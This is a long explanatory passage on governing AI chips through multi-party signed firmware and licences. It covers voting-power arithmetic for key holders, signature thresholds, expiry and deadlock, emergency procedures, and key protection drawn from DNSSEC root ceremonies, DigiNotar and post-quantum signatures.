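- B, C and D (6 votes): all three are needed.
- A, B, C and D (9 votes): nobody is needed.

That makes twelve swings, four each for A and B and two each for C and D, so their shares are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. C has twice as many votes as D but no more power. C and D matter only when exactly one of A and B signs, and then both are needed to reach six, because that signer's three votes plus C's two make only five.

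If we change the threshold and leave the votes alone, the shares change in ways that few negotiators would guess:

| Votes required | A (3 votes) | B (3 votes) | C (2 votes) | D (1 vote) | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | nobody |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | nobody |
| 7 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | A, B |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | everyone |

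With a threshold of seven votes, A and B each gain a veto, because three votes (9 − 7 + 1) are now enough to block an update. A and B have six votes between them and need one more, which either C or D can supply, so C's extra vote still gives it no more power than D. With a threshold of five or eight, C is as powerful as A, and D's key never affects the result.

Luxembourg was in D's position in the early years of the European Economic Community. *Voting power*, a blog post on the mathematics, explains that a decision needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number, so Luxembourg's one vote could never turn a defeat into a victory. Luxembourg would have gained power if another state with one vote had joined, because their two votes together could have changed the result.

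Other indices can give different answers. As *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains, the better-known Shapley–Shubik index depends on the order in which voters join. A holder's score is the share of all possible signing orders in which that holder supplies the decisive signature. In this example, the index agrees with the Banzhaf index when the threshold is six, but when the threshold is seven it gives A and B 5/12 each and C and D 1/12 each.

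The Banzhaf index also treats every vote as an independent coin toss. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested that assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. If votes were coin tosses, very close results would be far more common in large electorates than they are, so the index overstates the power of individual voters in those electorates.

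Whether voters behave like independent coin tosses affects how many votes large countries should get. Under the coin-toss theory, votes should rise with the square root of population, so a country with a hundred times as many people would get ten times as many votes. Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair, which would give it a hundred times as many. Their evidence comes from mass elections and doesn't show how five governments would vote, but governments are even less like tossed coins than individual voters are, because they have alliances and long memories.

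Suppose C and D in our example always vote together. With a threshold of seven, neither can block an update alone, but together they have the three votes needed. Or suppose the threshold is six and A and B never sign the same update. Every update then needs both C and D, so D can block any update with its single vote. Before an authority with weighted votes sets the threshold, it should check in this way which holders are likely to vote together and which are likely to refuse to sign together. The index is best for finding keys that have no power, since a holder with no swings can't affect any outcome, however the others vote.

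### Licences and the power to disable

A missing signature on an operating licence helps to stop the chip, but a missing signature on an update does not. The same number of required signatures can therefore give a holder very different powers.

Petrie and colleagues mention several possibilities: a licence might need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. If a licence needs k signatures out of n, then n − k + 1 holders must refuse in order to disable the chip. With five holders:

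- If one signature is enough, all five must refuse before the chip stops.
- If the licence needs three, any three can stop it.
- If it needs all five, any one holder can stop it.

Requiring all five holders to sign is even more fragile when licences must be renewed. Suppose chips need a new licence every month and each holder fails to sign one renewal in ten, independently of the others. The chance of at least one interruption in a year is 99.8 per cent if all five must sign, about 10 per cent if three must sign, and roughly one in 8,000 if one signature is enough. A well-run authority would miss far fewer renewals, but a unanimity rule would still make interruptions more frequent than any one holder's failures.

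Requiring two signatures out of five may be a reasonable compromise, since requiring only one would let any state license its own rule-breakers. A chip would be disabled only if four holders refused to sign, and no state could keep one running without help. Two close allies could still license each other's chips, so this works only if the authority trusts that no pair will cooperate in breaking the rules.

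This is a good reason to set separate signature requirements for licences and updates. Requiring four of the five key holders to sign may be sensible for updates that change the rules, but if licences also needed four signatures, any two holders could shut down every governed chip by refusing to sign.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more thorough off-switch made of thousands of small circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit controls an essential part of the chip's work and stops it when the circuit's allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so every restart requires fresh licences. As with his earlier licences, Petrie suggests a quorum of signers to guard against theft. A high quorum could keep chips from restarting after an ordinary power cut if the key holders were slow to respond.

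Ansari found proposals to require several jurisdictions to agree before a chip is disabled, but no detailed design for such an arrangement. There is also no prototype of the related idea that several parties must sign before a training run can begin.

### Different thresholds for different changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a file of settings, as long as each setting stays within a fixed range. In a five-key authority, three keyholders might be able to set the limit on training runs anywhere between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while changing the range or the code would require four. The chip can check whether a number is in range, so nobody could pass off a surveillance function as a small adjustment.

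The range of changes that the easier procedure allows needs as much thought as the threshold. A narrow range makes the procedure rarely useful, while a wide one lets three holders make most of the changes that should require four. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> may be acceptable to one country but ruinous for another that is halfway through training a larger model.

When a setting is just a number, the chip can also detect whether the holders are raising or lowering it, so tightening and loosening could require different numbers of holders. It seems prudent to let three holders tighten a limit when a danger appears and to require four to loosen it. But three holders could then impose a restriction hastily, and any two of them could keep it in place against the wishes of everyone else. If tightening took four holders and loosening took three, three holders could remove a safeguard that four had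 agreed on, and two could prevent its return.

Equal thresholds are simpler and avoid these problems. An authority that wants to be able to tighten the limits quickly could let three holders sign a temporary restriction, which would become permanent only if a fourth holder agreed.

The chip can't determine whether a complete firmware update loosens or tightens the restrictions, because a new version may close one loophole, permit one technique and forbid another. Any update that contains new code should therefore need the higher number of signatures, regardless of its label.

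The chip also has to store the list of key holders and the signature thresholds in protected memory that ordinary firmware can't alter. Suppose the authority requires five signatures to change the list but only four for ordinary firmware. If the chip stores the list inside the firmware, four holders can get around the five-signature requirement by signing a new version with a different list. A small piece of permanent code would accept changes to the protected memory only with the higher number of signatures. This code would be much easier to write than code that judged future rules, because it would only have to count signatures.

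### Changing the list of key holders

A long-lived authority will sometimes need to admit a holder, remove one or replace a lost key. Any change in n forces a choice about k. Starting from four signatures out of five, the options are:

| Change | New rule | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Admit one holder, still require four | 4 of 6 | 3 |
| Admit one holder, require five | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| Expel one holder, still require four | 4 of 4 | 1 |
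| Expel one holder, require three | 3 of 4 | 2 |

Admitting a new member makes updates either harder to block or harder to pass. Four holders that agree for the moment could make a temporary advantage permanent by admitting several friendly states and leaving the requirement at four signatures, so that two dissatisfied members could no longer block anything. A treaty should fix in advance how the number of required signatures (k) changes with the number of holders (n). It should also require the newcomer to sign the update that admits it, to prove that its key works.

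Key holders could use expulsions to lower the number of signatures an update needs. Suppose A, B, C and D expel E and reduce the requirement to three of four. A, B and C can then expel D and reduce it to two of three. A and B can then expel C and reduce it to one of two, after which either of them could pass any update alone. Each step would have all the signatures the chip required at the time.

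The simplest defence is to leave k unchanged after an expulsion. A, B, C and D would then gain nothing by removing E, since they would still need four signatures and each would have a veto. A second expulsion would leave too few holders to approve any update, so an update that removes one key should also add another. The remaining holders might still choose a compliant replacement, which is a reason for the treaty to specify who may nominate one.

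If E is an approver, it can block its own expulsion even after breaking the agreement. The others could put a new list into future chips, but E would keep its veto over the old ones.

The chip's design may also make the list impossible to change. Petrie's embedded off-switch has its public keys hardwired into the circuits, so nobody can alter them after manufacture. An expelled state would keep its influence over licences for existing chips, and a new member would have none. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if keys are stolen. The authority could also update its list with each new batch. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so an outdated list might matter for several years.

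Even where updates can change the list, each chip's copy changes only when that chip is updated. Suppose one update replaces E's key with F's, and the next relies on F's signature. A chip that missed the first update while in storage won't accept F's signature, so its owner has to install the two in order. Until the first is installed, the chip still counts E's signature. The authority would need to keep every past change to the list available for as long as old chips were in use.

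States can also break up. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia told the United Nations by letter that it was taking over the Soviet seat on the Security Council, and no vote followed. When Serbia and Montenegro tried to keep Yugoslavia's seat in the General Assembly in 1992, the UN refused, and they joined as a new member in 2000. Both outcomes depended on what other governments would accept.

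A chip would accept a signature from anyone who had the private key, which might be a general, a breakaway province or a clerk who had taken the device home. If two rival governments each had a copy, either could sign for the old state. The chip would count their signatures as one, so neither could gain an extra vote, but either could sign an update that the other opposed. The remaining holders would have to decide which government to recognise and sign a change to the list. Under a four-of-five rule, all four would have to agree, so any one of them could demand something in return for signing.

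If every update required signatures from all five keys and a civil war destroyed one, the remaining holders could not replace it, because that update would also need the missing key's signature. The rules on every existing chip would then be frozen. An authority that wants unanimity for ordinary updates should therefore let fewer than all of its members replace a lost key. But the other members could then remove a holder's veto by falsely claiming that its key was lost and replacing it, so the security of the veto depends on the rule for deciding that a key is lost.

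## Handling expiry, emergencies and deadlock

When key holders can't agree on a new rule, or one of them loses its key, governed chips normally keep their current rule. But if that rule has an expiry date, a missing signature can stop the chips.

### Why updates expire

In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, each update expires after a set period, such as three months. A clock on the chip tracks this period, and the chip locks down if the owner hasn't installed newer firmware by then. The threat of lockdown makes owners accept restrictions they would rather avoid. Even rules that nobody disputes need replacing regularly, because engineers will find bugs and developers will invent techniques that the rules don't cover.

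Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of perhaps one month for the earliest firmware, so that fixes spread quickly, and longer lifetimes as the firmware becomes more reliable. If AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes, the authority could shorten the lifetimes again.

They also consider leaving out expiry. Owners would instead prove which version their chips were running, and other states would retaliate against anyone who fell behind. But if chips can return to earlier versions, an owner can prove it has installed the new rules, then go back to the old ones. If chips can't go back, a state can quietly delay its update until everyone else has installed theirs. For a while, only its chips can do what the new rules forbid.

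Expiry limits how long a state can delay. A shorter licence lifetime limits it further, but data centres that keep their chips offline then have to bring in licence files more often. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so a licence could enter the data centre without anything leaving by the same route.

### When Microsoft's certificates expired

Expiry doesn't have to stop a device. Windows PCs use Secure Boot to check the signatures on their startup software. The check relies on certificates, files that contain a public key, its owner's name and an expiry date. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, and they expired on three dates in 2026, listed in its *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025).

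| Expiry date | What Microsoft used the certificate for | What still worked on a PC without the replacement | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Changing the lists of trusted and banned startup software | The existing lists | Adding newly discovered threats to the banned list |
| 27 June | Signing startup software from other companies, including Linux | Software signed earlier | Starting software signed only with the new key |
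| 19 October | Signing Windows' own startup program | The version already installed | Newer versions, including security fixes |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted in February that PCs would still start and install ordinary Windows updates. Microsoft's release notes of 14 July, quoted in Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), gave the same account after two of the expiry dates had passed. AlmaLinux (2026), which produces a version of Linux, reported that existing systems started exactly as before. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* described the same outcome after the October expiry date. The evidence about what stopped comes mainly from Microsoft's own account of what it could no longer supply.

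The PCs kept starting because their firmware didn't check the expiry date. CIQ's *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* explains that the firmware has no reliable way to verify the clock at startup. According to Debian (2026), firmware that follows the Secure Boot specification should ignore the dates anyway. So when the old keys expired, Microsoft stopped using them to sign new software, but software already signed with them kept working.

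Letting devices keep running after their certificates expire would be a poor model for chips that enforce rules, since an owner who disliked the new rules could skip the update and keep computing. But shutting PCs down at expiry would have punished many people who had not refused the update. Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024, and Windows Latest reports that a significant number of PCs still lacked the new ones at the June deadline. Some PCs first needed new firmware from their manufacturer, which may offer it only for models it still supports. Data centres have full-time staff and would probably do better, but with three-month lifetimes they would face four deadlines a year instead of one every fifteen years.

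A different set of Microsoft certificates will have a harder deadline. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that PCs without the replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update in May or June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. An administrator can restore a supported PC by downloading the missing update separately and installing it. A governed chip needs a similar way to recover, so even when locked it must be able to check and install a properly signed update.

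Microsoft needed help from PC manufacturers to replace its certificates. The manufacturers had no obvious reason to hold the replacements back, but the members of a multilateral update authority might well have one.

### One refusal and a deadline

Suppose an authority has five key holders, A to E. An update needs four signatures, including those of A and B, who are approvers.

- **1 January:** Version 1 takes effect. It limits the size of training runs and expires on 1 April.
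- **1 February:** Engineers discover that developers can hide part of a training run by splitting it between two linked clusters.
- **15 February:** The engineers finish version 2, which closes this loophole. A, C, D and E sign it.
- **1 March:** B announces that it will sign only if A lifts an unrelated trade restriction.
- **1 April:** Version 1 expires.

If the chips lock, all of them stop on 1 April, including B's. This prevents anyone from exploiting the loophole, but it also stops every other use of the chips. The side that can better afford the stoppage has the advantage. Suppose a month without chips would cost A $60 billion and B $10 billion. If A expects B to risk that $10 billion by holding out for a month, A is better off making any concession that costs it less than $60 billion.

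If B were the cheating state in Aarne and Petrie's example, with its chips already free of the rules, the stoppage would do it little harm, and B would get further ahead every day the stoppage lasted.

If the chips fall back to a baseline ruleset, small jobs and perhaps some approved services continue, but large training runs stop. B can then threaten A's frontier research but not most of its economy. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline that allowed most uses other than research could make extensions unnecessary, because expiry would be less catastrophic.

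In the third setting, a smaller quorum can extend version 1 without changing it. If A, C and D extend it to 1 July, every chip keeps working and B's threat of a shutdown fails. But the loophole stays open for another three months, and more people know about it because five governments have examined the repair. B can again refuse to sign version 2 in July, and A may eventually make the trade concession to get the repair.

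What happens to the chips at expiry affects which side gains from a deadlock. If the chips lock, a key holder that wants to stop AI development can do so by refusing every update. If a few holders can extend the old version, a holder that likes the existing rules can keep them by refusing every replacement.

### How many holders should be able to extend?

Aarne and Petrie say that an extension might need only one approver's signature, or that the chips could require a majority. The choice affects both how easily holders can cause a shutdown and how easily they can keep using old rules after agreeing to new ones.

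| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals that stop the chips | Holders needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

With five holders, the last two columns always add up to six, so requiring one more signature makes a secret extension harder but a shutdown easier to cause.

If one signature is enough for an extension, the chips could keep running through a war that left only one holder able to sign. However, any holder that disliked a new restriction could avoid it by extending its own chips alone. If an extension needs four signatures, B and one ally can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

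A majority of three seems the best compromise for five holders, but only if A and B have no special veto over extensions. Otherwise B could still shut everything down alone. A majority works less well with only three approvers because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, any two could refuse to extend and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage, since a group of holders could use it to demand stricter safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

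The authority could also avoid last-minute threats by extending the expiry date early. If the holders met every month and set it three months ahead each time, a failed meeting would still leave them two months to negotiate. But an owner could use the remaining time to put off installing new rules.

### Signing new rules while extending old ones

Suppose instead that B signs version 2 along with everyone else, and that one signature is enough for an extension. B also secretly extends version 1 for some of its own data centres. The chips there receive a valid extension and can't detect that version 2 exists. Rollback protection doesn't help, because these chips never installed version 2. B's developers can then keep using the loophole that everyone else has closed.

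Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies for this double signing. One is to require more signatures for an extension, so that B would need accomplices, but that makes it easier for a group of holders to shut down the chips.

Another option is for chips to prove remotely which firmware they are running. B would then have to account for every chip that didn't report version 2. It could claim that some had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Other states might be reassured if they could verify that the missing chips would get no more operating licences. But this would work only if B couldn't issue those licences by itself.

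The most ambitious remedy is to keep each holder's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every approval and keeps a record of what it has signed. Suppose B's device approves version 2 as approval number 41. If B had secretly extended version 1 just before, the other holders would see that approval 40 was missing. If B tried to extend version 1 afterwards, the device would block the attempt because it would conflict with version 2.

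Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and some of them are difficult. Honest holders may have good reason to sign both an extension and a new version. For example, they might extend version 1 to 1 July during a real deadlock and then agree on version 2 in late April. The device would have to let them sign version 2, but the extension would still be valid, so owners could keep using version 1 until July. Short extensions would reduce this problem.

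The numbering also fails if B has kept a copy of its private key outside the device. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a holder did not sign an update would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key. The other holders couldn't demand evidence from a copy they didn't know about.

### The case for letting one holder stop frontier research

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting that any approver could stop the whole industry. If advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, it seems wrong for the country that profits most from it to decide alone whether to continue. With a veto, development would continue only if all the major parties at risk consented.

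The five holders in the earlier example would support a restriction at risks of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. If all five must agree to a new restriction, it can't pass until the risk reaches 20 per cent. But if permission to do research expires and all five must renew it, research stops at 1 per cent. So expiry moves the decision from the holder most willing to take risks to the most cautious one.

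The objection to this veto is that it invites extortion. B can block research to win a trade concession and can always claim that it fears a disaster. A state with little frontier research of its own loses little by refusing consent. Only governments with their own key can refuse, though most of the people at risk live in countries that share a key or have none.

Still, a leading AI developer that refuses to stop also imposes a risk on everyone else. The demand it calls extortion might be a reasonable one for safety tests or for compensation for that risk.

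Requiring two refusals to block a renewal seems better than giving each holder a veto. If renewing permission for frontier research needed any four of the five signatures, research in this example would stop at 2 per cent instead of 1. B would also need an ally to hold up everyone's research for a trade concession. The United States and China might each prefer their own veto, but then each would be exposed to the other's.

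### Separating research from deployed services

A power to stop research is much easier to defend if it doesn't also stop services that people rely on. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto to chips used for research and development, while chips that run deployed models follow a baseline ruleset that prevents research. B's refusal would then halt training runs on 1 April, but a hospital could keep using its diagnostic software. The authority wouldn't need two kinds of hardware, because a research chip could switch to the deployment rules when its firmware expired.

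However, the two uses are difficult to tell apart. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Much of that work looks like ordinary use of a model. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its computing power to run models and 20 per cent to train them, when the whole data centre is working on a single training run. They hope guarantee processors will be able to recognise reinforcement learning, but this is still a research project.

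A simpler rule would let deployment chips run only approved models and prevent any changes to those models. The chips could not train a model, but they could still help with research, since an approved model can write code for its successor or generate its training data. In a deadlock, this separation would probably slow frontier research a great deal without ending it. The key holders might also argue about which models to approve.

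### An emergency procedure

In the timeline, developers can exploit the loophole from 1 February, or earlier if they found it first. The authority needs a way to respond before it has settled its trade dispute. A temporary restriction with a lower signature requirement would allow this, and the procedure for five holders could work as follows:

- Any three holders can start it, and nobody has a veto.
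- They can only lower numerical limits or switch off functions on a list that the authority agreed on in advance.
- The restriction lasts 30 days, after which the chip restores its earlier settings without needing a signature.
- Keeping the restriction for longer requires the same signatures as an ordinary update.
- Emergency restrictions can apply for no more than 60 days in any year.
- The holders that signed must publish their evidence within two weeks, and outside experts then review the decision.

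The chip can enforce all of these except the last. The code that enforces them should be permanent, because otherwise an ordinary update could remove the time limits.

The procedure can't loosen rules because even a month might be long enough for a developer to finish a dangerous training run, and restoring the limit afterwards would not undo the training.

It also can't install new code, even to repair a flaw, because three holders could hide other changes in the repair. If the repair lapsed automatically, the chip would return to the older version just after the repair had shown everyone where the flaw was. Switching off the vulnerable function is safer. On 2 February, three holders could disable the links between large clusters, and the engineers would have a month to finish version 2 and collect signatures.

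If B still refused to sign, the links would come back on in early March with the loophole open, which is a serious weakness. But if the restriction lasted until the holders agreed to lift it, any three of them could make a permanent rule by declaring an emergency.

The procedure also works only if owners need a new file from the authority soon after a restriction is signed. An owner whose firmware was valid until 1 April could ignore a 30-day restriction signed on 2 February, because it would lapse long before the owner had to install anything. The restriction therefore has to come with an operating licence, and licences must be short. If chips needed a new licence every week, a 30-day restriction would apply to each of them for at least 23 days. With monthly licences, some owners could avoid almost all of it.

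Holders could then get around an emergency restriction by issuing licences that omitted it. If two signatures were enough for a licence, two allies could do this for each other's chips. If licences needed three signatures during an emergency, at least one of the holders that had declared the emergency would have to sign any such licence. But any three holders could then stop every chip by refusing to sign licences, so the higher requirement should end when the emergency does.

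## Guarding the keys and checking that chips obey them

The rules for counting signatures work only if nobody except the holder can use a key and the chip counts the signatures correctly. Under a four-of-five rule, a thief with copies of four keys could approve an update without the holders' consent. So could a factory that secretly built the chips to accept any update signed with a sixth key alone. Well-tested methods exist for protecting keys, but states that distrust each other have never jointly checked chips on this scale.

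### From key generation to revocation

A key holder starts by generating its key pair inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing the private key. The HSM makes the key from random numbers, and if its randomness were poor, the manufacturer might be able to guess the key. A state would therefore want an HSM it had built or examined itself. It would also need a backup of the key, because otherwise it could lose its vote if a fire destroyed the HSM. The holder gives the authority the public key and signs a test message to prove that it has the private one.

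The holder's engineers read each update's source code, but chips run the compiled file, which may not match it. In 2020 intruders altered the build system at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, so that it added a backdoor while compiling clean source code. The company signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

Reproducible builds help protect against a corrupted build system. Two engineers who compile the same code usually get slightly different files, because the compiler records the time or handles the parts in a different order. If the developers remove these differences, everyone gets the same file. Each key holder can then compile the code on its own machines and compare hashes with the others. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to corrupt all their build systems in the same way. A corrupted compiler that they all shared could do that,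 so at least one holder should rebuild the compiler using an unrelated one.

The holder then signs the file in a signing ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. An offline computer displays the hash, the witnesses compare it with the hash they calculated themselves, and the HSM signs. Each state could hold a ceremony at home with foreign witnesses and send out only the signature, so states wouldn't have to bring their keys together.

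Next, the authority publishes the source code, the file and the signatures in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log's software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash summarises the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. Proving that a file is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, which fit on the memory stick with the update. If chips refused files without this proof, nobody could send a secret update to one victim. A dishonest log operator might still show some chips a false log, so chips should also require signatures on the final hash from observers in several states.

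Holders should replace their keys from time to time, because a thief may have copied one without anyone noticing. If a holder suspects theft, the authority should revoke the key immediately.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that a forger can't redirect users to a false address. These signatures all depend on a single root key. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate and publishes the rules under the name IANA. The root key signs working keys, which the American company Verisign uses to sign the list of top-level domains such as .com.

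IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to be present when anyone uses the key.

| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Open the two safes | Also one of the two controllers for each safe |
| Activate the HSM | Also three of seven crypto officers |
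| Rebuild the key that protects the backups | Five of seven recovery share holders |

The officers and share holders come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. An officer carries only a metal key to a deposit box inside the safe, which contains a smartcard that helps to activate the HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the PIN for all the smartcards as 11223344. Publishing it does little harm, because the cards are useless to anyone who can't get into the room. Recovery shares are easier to misuse because their holders keep them elsewhere, which may be why recovery takes five people. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. An update authority should copy this check, which would help it discover a lost key before an emergency.

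According to IANA, if 5 per cent of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group who would collude to misuse the key is below one in a million. The crypto officers provide little of this protection, since the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 266 if their honesty is independent. Also requiring a dishonest administrator, witness and pair of safe controllers lowers this to roughly one in 11 million. But those four people work on ICANN's side. If their employer told them to cooperate, or a government told their employer, preventing misuse would depend on the officers alone.

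The officers' quorum is low because the root key's signatures expire, much as operating licences do. Each is valid for at most 21 days, and if nobody made new ones, computers that check signatures would eventually reject every answer. Signing requires three of the seven officers, so it would stop only if at least five refused.

Ceremonies alternate between El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia. On 11 February 2020, a day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo found they couldn't open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that DNSSEC would continue without interruption and that the ceremony could move to Virginia if necessary. A locksmith drilled out the lock, according to The Register (2020), and the ceremony began on 15 February, three days late. The delay did no harm because the staff were preparing signatures for the quarter that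 started in April. An authority that renewed licences every week would have much less time to fix such a problem.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, when the officers couldn't travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) explains that four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who acted in their place. This let the ceremony go ahead, but the independent officers had no physical control over the root key that day. Rival states would never agree to post their keys to each other, so an update authority needs separate signing sites from the start. Shortly before that ceremony, IANA had changed its policy to let staff make signatures further in advance and lock them away. Stored licences could help a chip authority through a similar emergency, but anyone who stole them could keep chips running against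 the key holders' wishes.

ICANN replaced the root key for the second time on 11 October 2026. The first replacement, in October 2018, came a year late because engineers had seen confusing signals about whether the internet was ready. ICANN had meant to replace the key every three years, and it blames the longer gap on the pandemic and on new HSMs that required a new key. It published that key in January 2025, and more than 95 per cent of the DNS servers that report their status had accepted it before the change. On 15 October ICANN announced that the change was complete as planned, though it was investigating reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

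DNS servers learn of a new root key through a message signed with the old one, and wait 30 days before trusting it. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, someone who introduced a false key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month. Governed chips could similarly accept a new list of key holders only with proof that it had been in the public log for 30 days. That would give a state time to notice that the others were removing it. But the authority would need a faster way to replace a stolen key. For instance, each holder could register a spare key in advance and keep it at another site.

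The DNS root shows that a widely dispersed group can guard a key reliably for years, but it is weaker evidence that rivals could do so. Both sites are in the United States, even though the US government gave up its formal oversight of these functions in 2016. There is also only one root key, and the officers control access to it. If ICANN's staff found a way to use the key without them, the signature would look the same.

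### DigiNotar

Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011 there were more than a hundred of these authorities, and browsers would accept a certificate for almost any website from any of them. That summer an intruder broke into one, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google to around 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran.

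DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, and the intruder doesn't seem to have copied the keys. The intruder didn't need to, because the HSMs signed whatever the company's servers sent them. An HSM protects a key from theft but can't check whether a signing request is honest, so the people at a ceremony have to compare hashes themselves.

Having many authorities made the system weaker, because an attacker needed to break into only one. If a hundred authorities each had a 1 per cent chance of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be 63 per cent. If there were instead five key holders with the same risk, and an update needed four signatures, the chance that an attacker could sign one would be about one in 20 million. Both figures assume independent risks, so if the key holders shared software, the real risk could be far higher than the second figure. A system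 that accepts an operating licence from any one of five states would have the same weakness that DigiNotar exposed, although a thief could only keep chips running, not change their rules.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but kept it secret. The public found out at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a strange warning from the Chrome browser. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government's own websites used its certificates, so the loss of trust also disrupted services that had nothing to do with the attack. Engineers at Google responded with public logs of certificates, which let the owner of a website find false certificates in its name. An update log would similarly let key holders discover signatures they never made.

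### Separate signatures, split keys and threshold signatures

Under the rules described so far, each holder has its own key and the chip counts the signatures. Cryptographers can also divide a single key among several people.

Secret sharing splits a key into pieces so that a certain number of them can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key can use the line y = 5 + 3x and give each person one point: 8 at x = 1, 11 at x = 2 and 14 at x = 3. Any two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. One point gives no information about the key, because a line through it can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a particular kind of arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve when more than two people are required. IANA's recovery shares use a scheme of this kind.

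Rival states couldn't safely sign updates this way, because whenever they rebuild the key, one machine holds all of it. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and then sign alone.

Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses its piece to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. If the holders also generated the pieces jointly, the complete key never exists.

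| | Separate signatures | Secret sharing | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there ever one key that can approve an update alone? | No | Yes, whenever the holders rebuild it | No, if they generate the pieces jointly |
| Can the chip see who signed? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| What does the chip store? | Every holder's public key | One public key | One public key |
| How do the holders admit a new member? | They update every chip | They make new pieces | They make new pieces |

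Threshold signatures let the holders replace a member without updating any chips, which is convenient but also a serious drawback for states that distrust each other. Four of five holders could secretly make new pieces of the key for themselves and leave out the fifth, and neither the chips nor the public could detect the change. Old pieces would also keep working if enough former holders had kept them. And because the signature doesn't show who signed, a chip can't check whether a particular approver did.

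States should therefore use separate signatures between themselves, but a split key makes more sense within a state. China, for example, could divide its key between three agencies, and the chip would still receive one Chinese signature. This would protect China from a single disloyal official without affecting other states' votes.

### Signatures that survive quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key for the signature methods in common use today. Nobody has built such a machine, but a chip may stay in service for years, and if its permanent code supports only these methods, no update can make that code safe.

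In 2024 the US standards institute NIST published new signature methods that should resist quantum computers. Their main drawback is size. A signature in a medium-strength version of ML-DSA, the main new method, takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current method. This is an obstacle for the DNS. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* explains that the larger answers can exceed the usual size limits for a quick reply, and that the new signatures protect a domain fully only if every level up to the root supports them. The root key still uses RSA, an older method that a quantum computer could break.

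Signature size matters much less for governed chips, because four ML-DSA signatures add about 13 kilobytes to a firmware file that is probably several megabytes. The designers could require both a conventional signature and an ML-DSA signature from every key holder, so a forger would have to break both methods.

Another family of quantum-resistant methods depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand very well. Some of these methods give the holder a large supply of numbered keys, each of which can safely sign only once. If the holder restores an old backup and reuses a key, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. These methods suit firmware, which needs few signatures, but only if the holder carefully tracks which keys have been used.

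### Proving that a holder did not sign

Double signing is hard to rule out because signing leaves no mark on the public key. Anyone can check that a signature exists, but a key holder can't show that it has never made another one. A state could sign a secret extension of the old rules, store it offline and use it months later.

An HSM that counts its signatures can't by itself rule out unlogged ones, because a careful holder has a backup of the key that could sign without changing the count. Each holder could instead generate a different key in each of two HSMs that never release their keys. The chip would store both public keys and count them as one vote. Inspectors could then compare both counters with the public log. They would have to watch the holder generate the keys, and trust HSMs that the holder would probably prefer to build itself.

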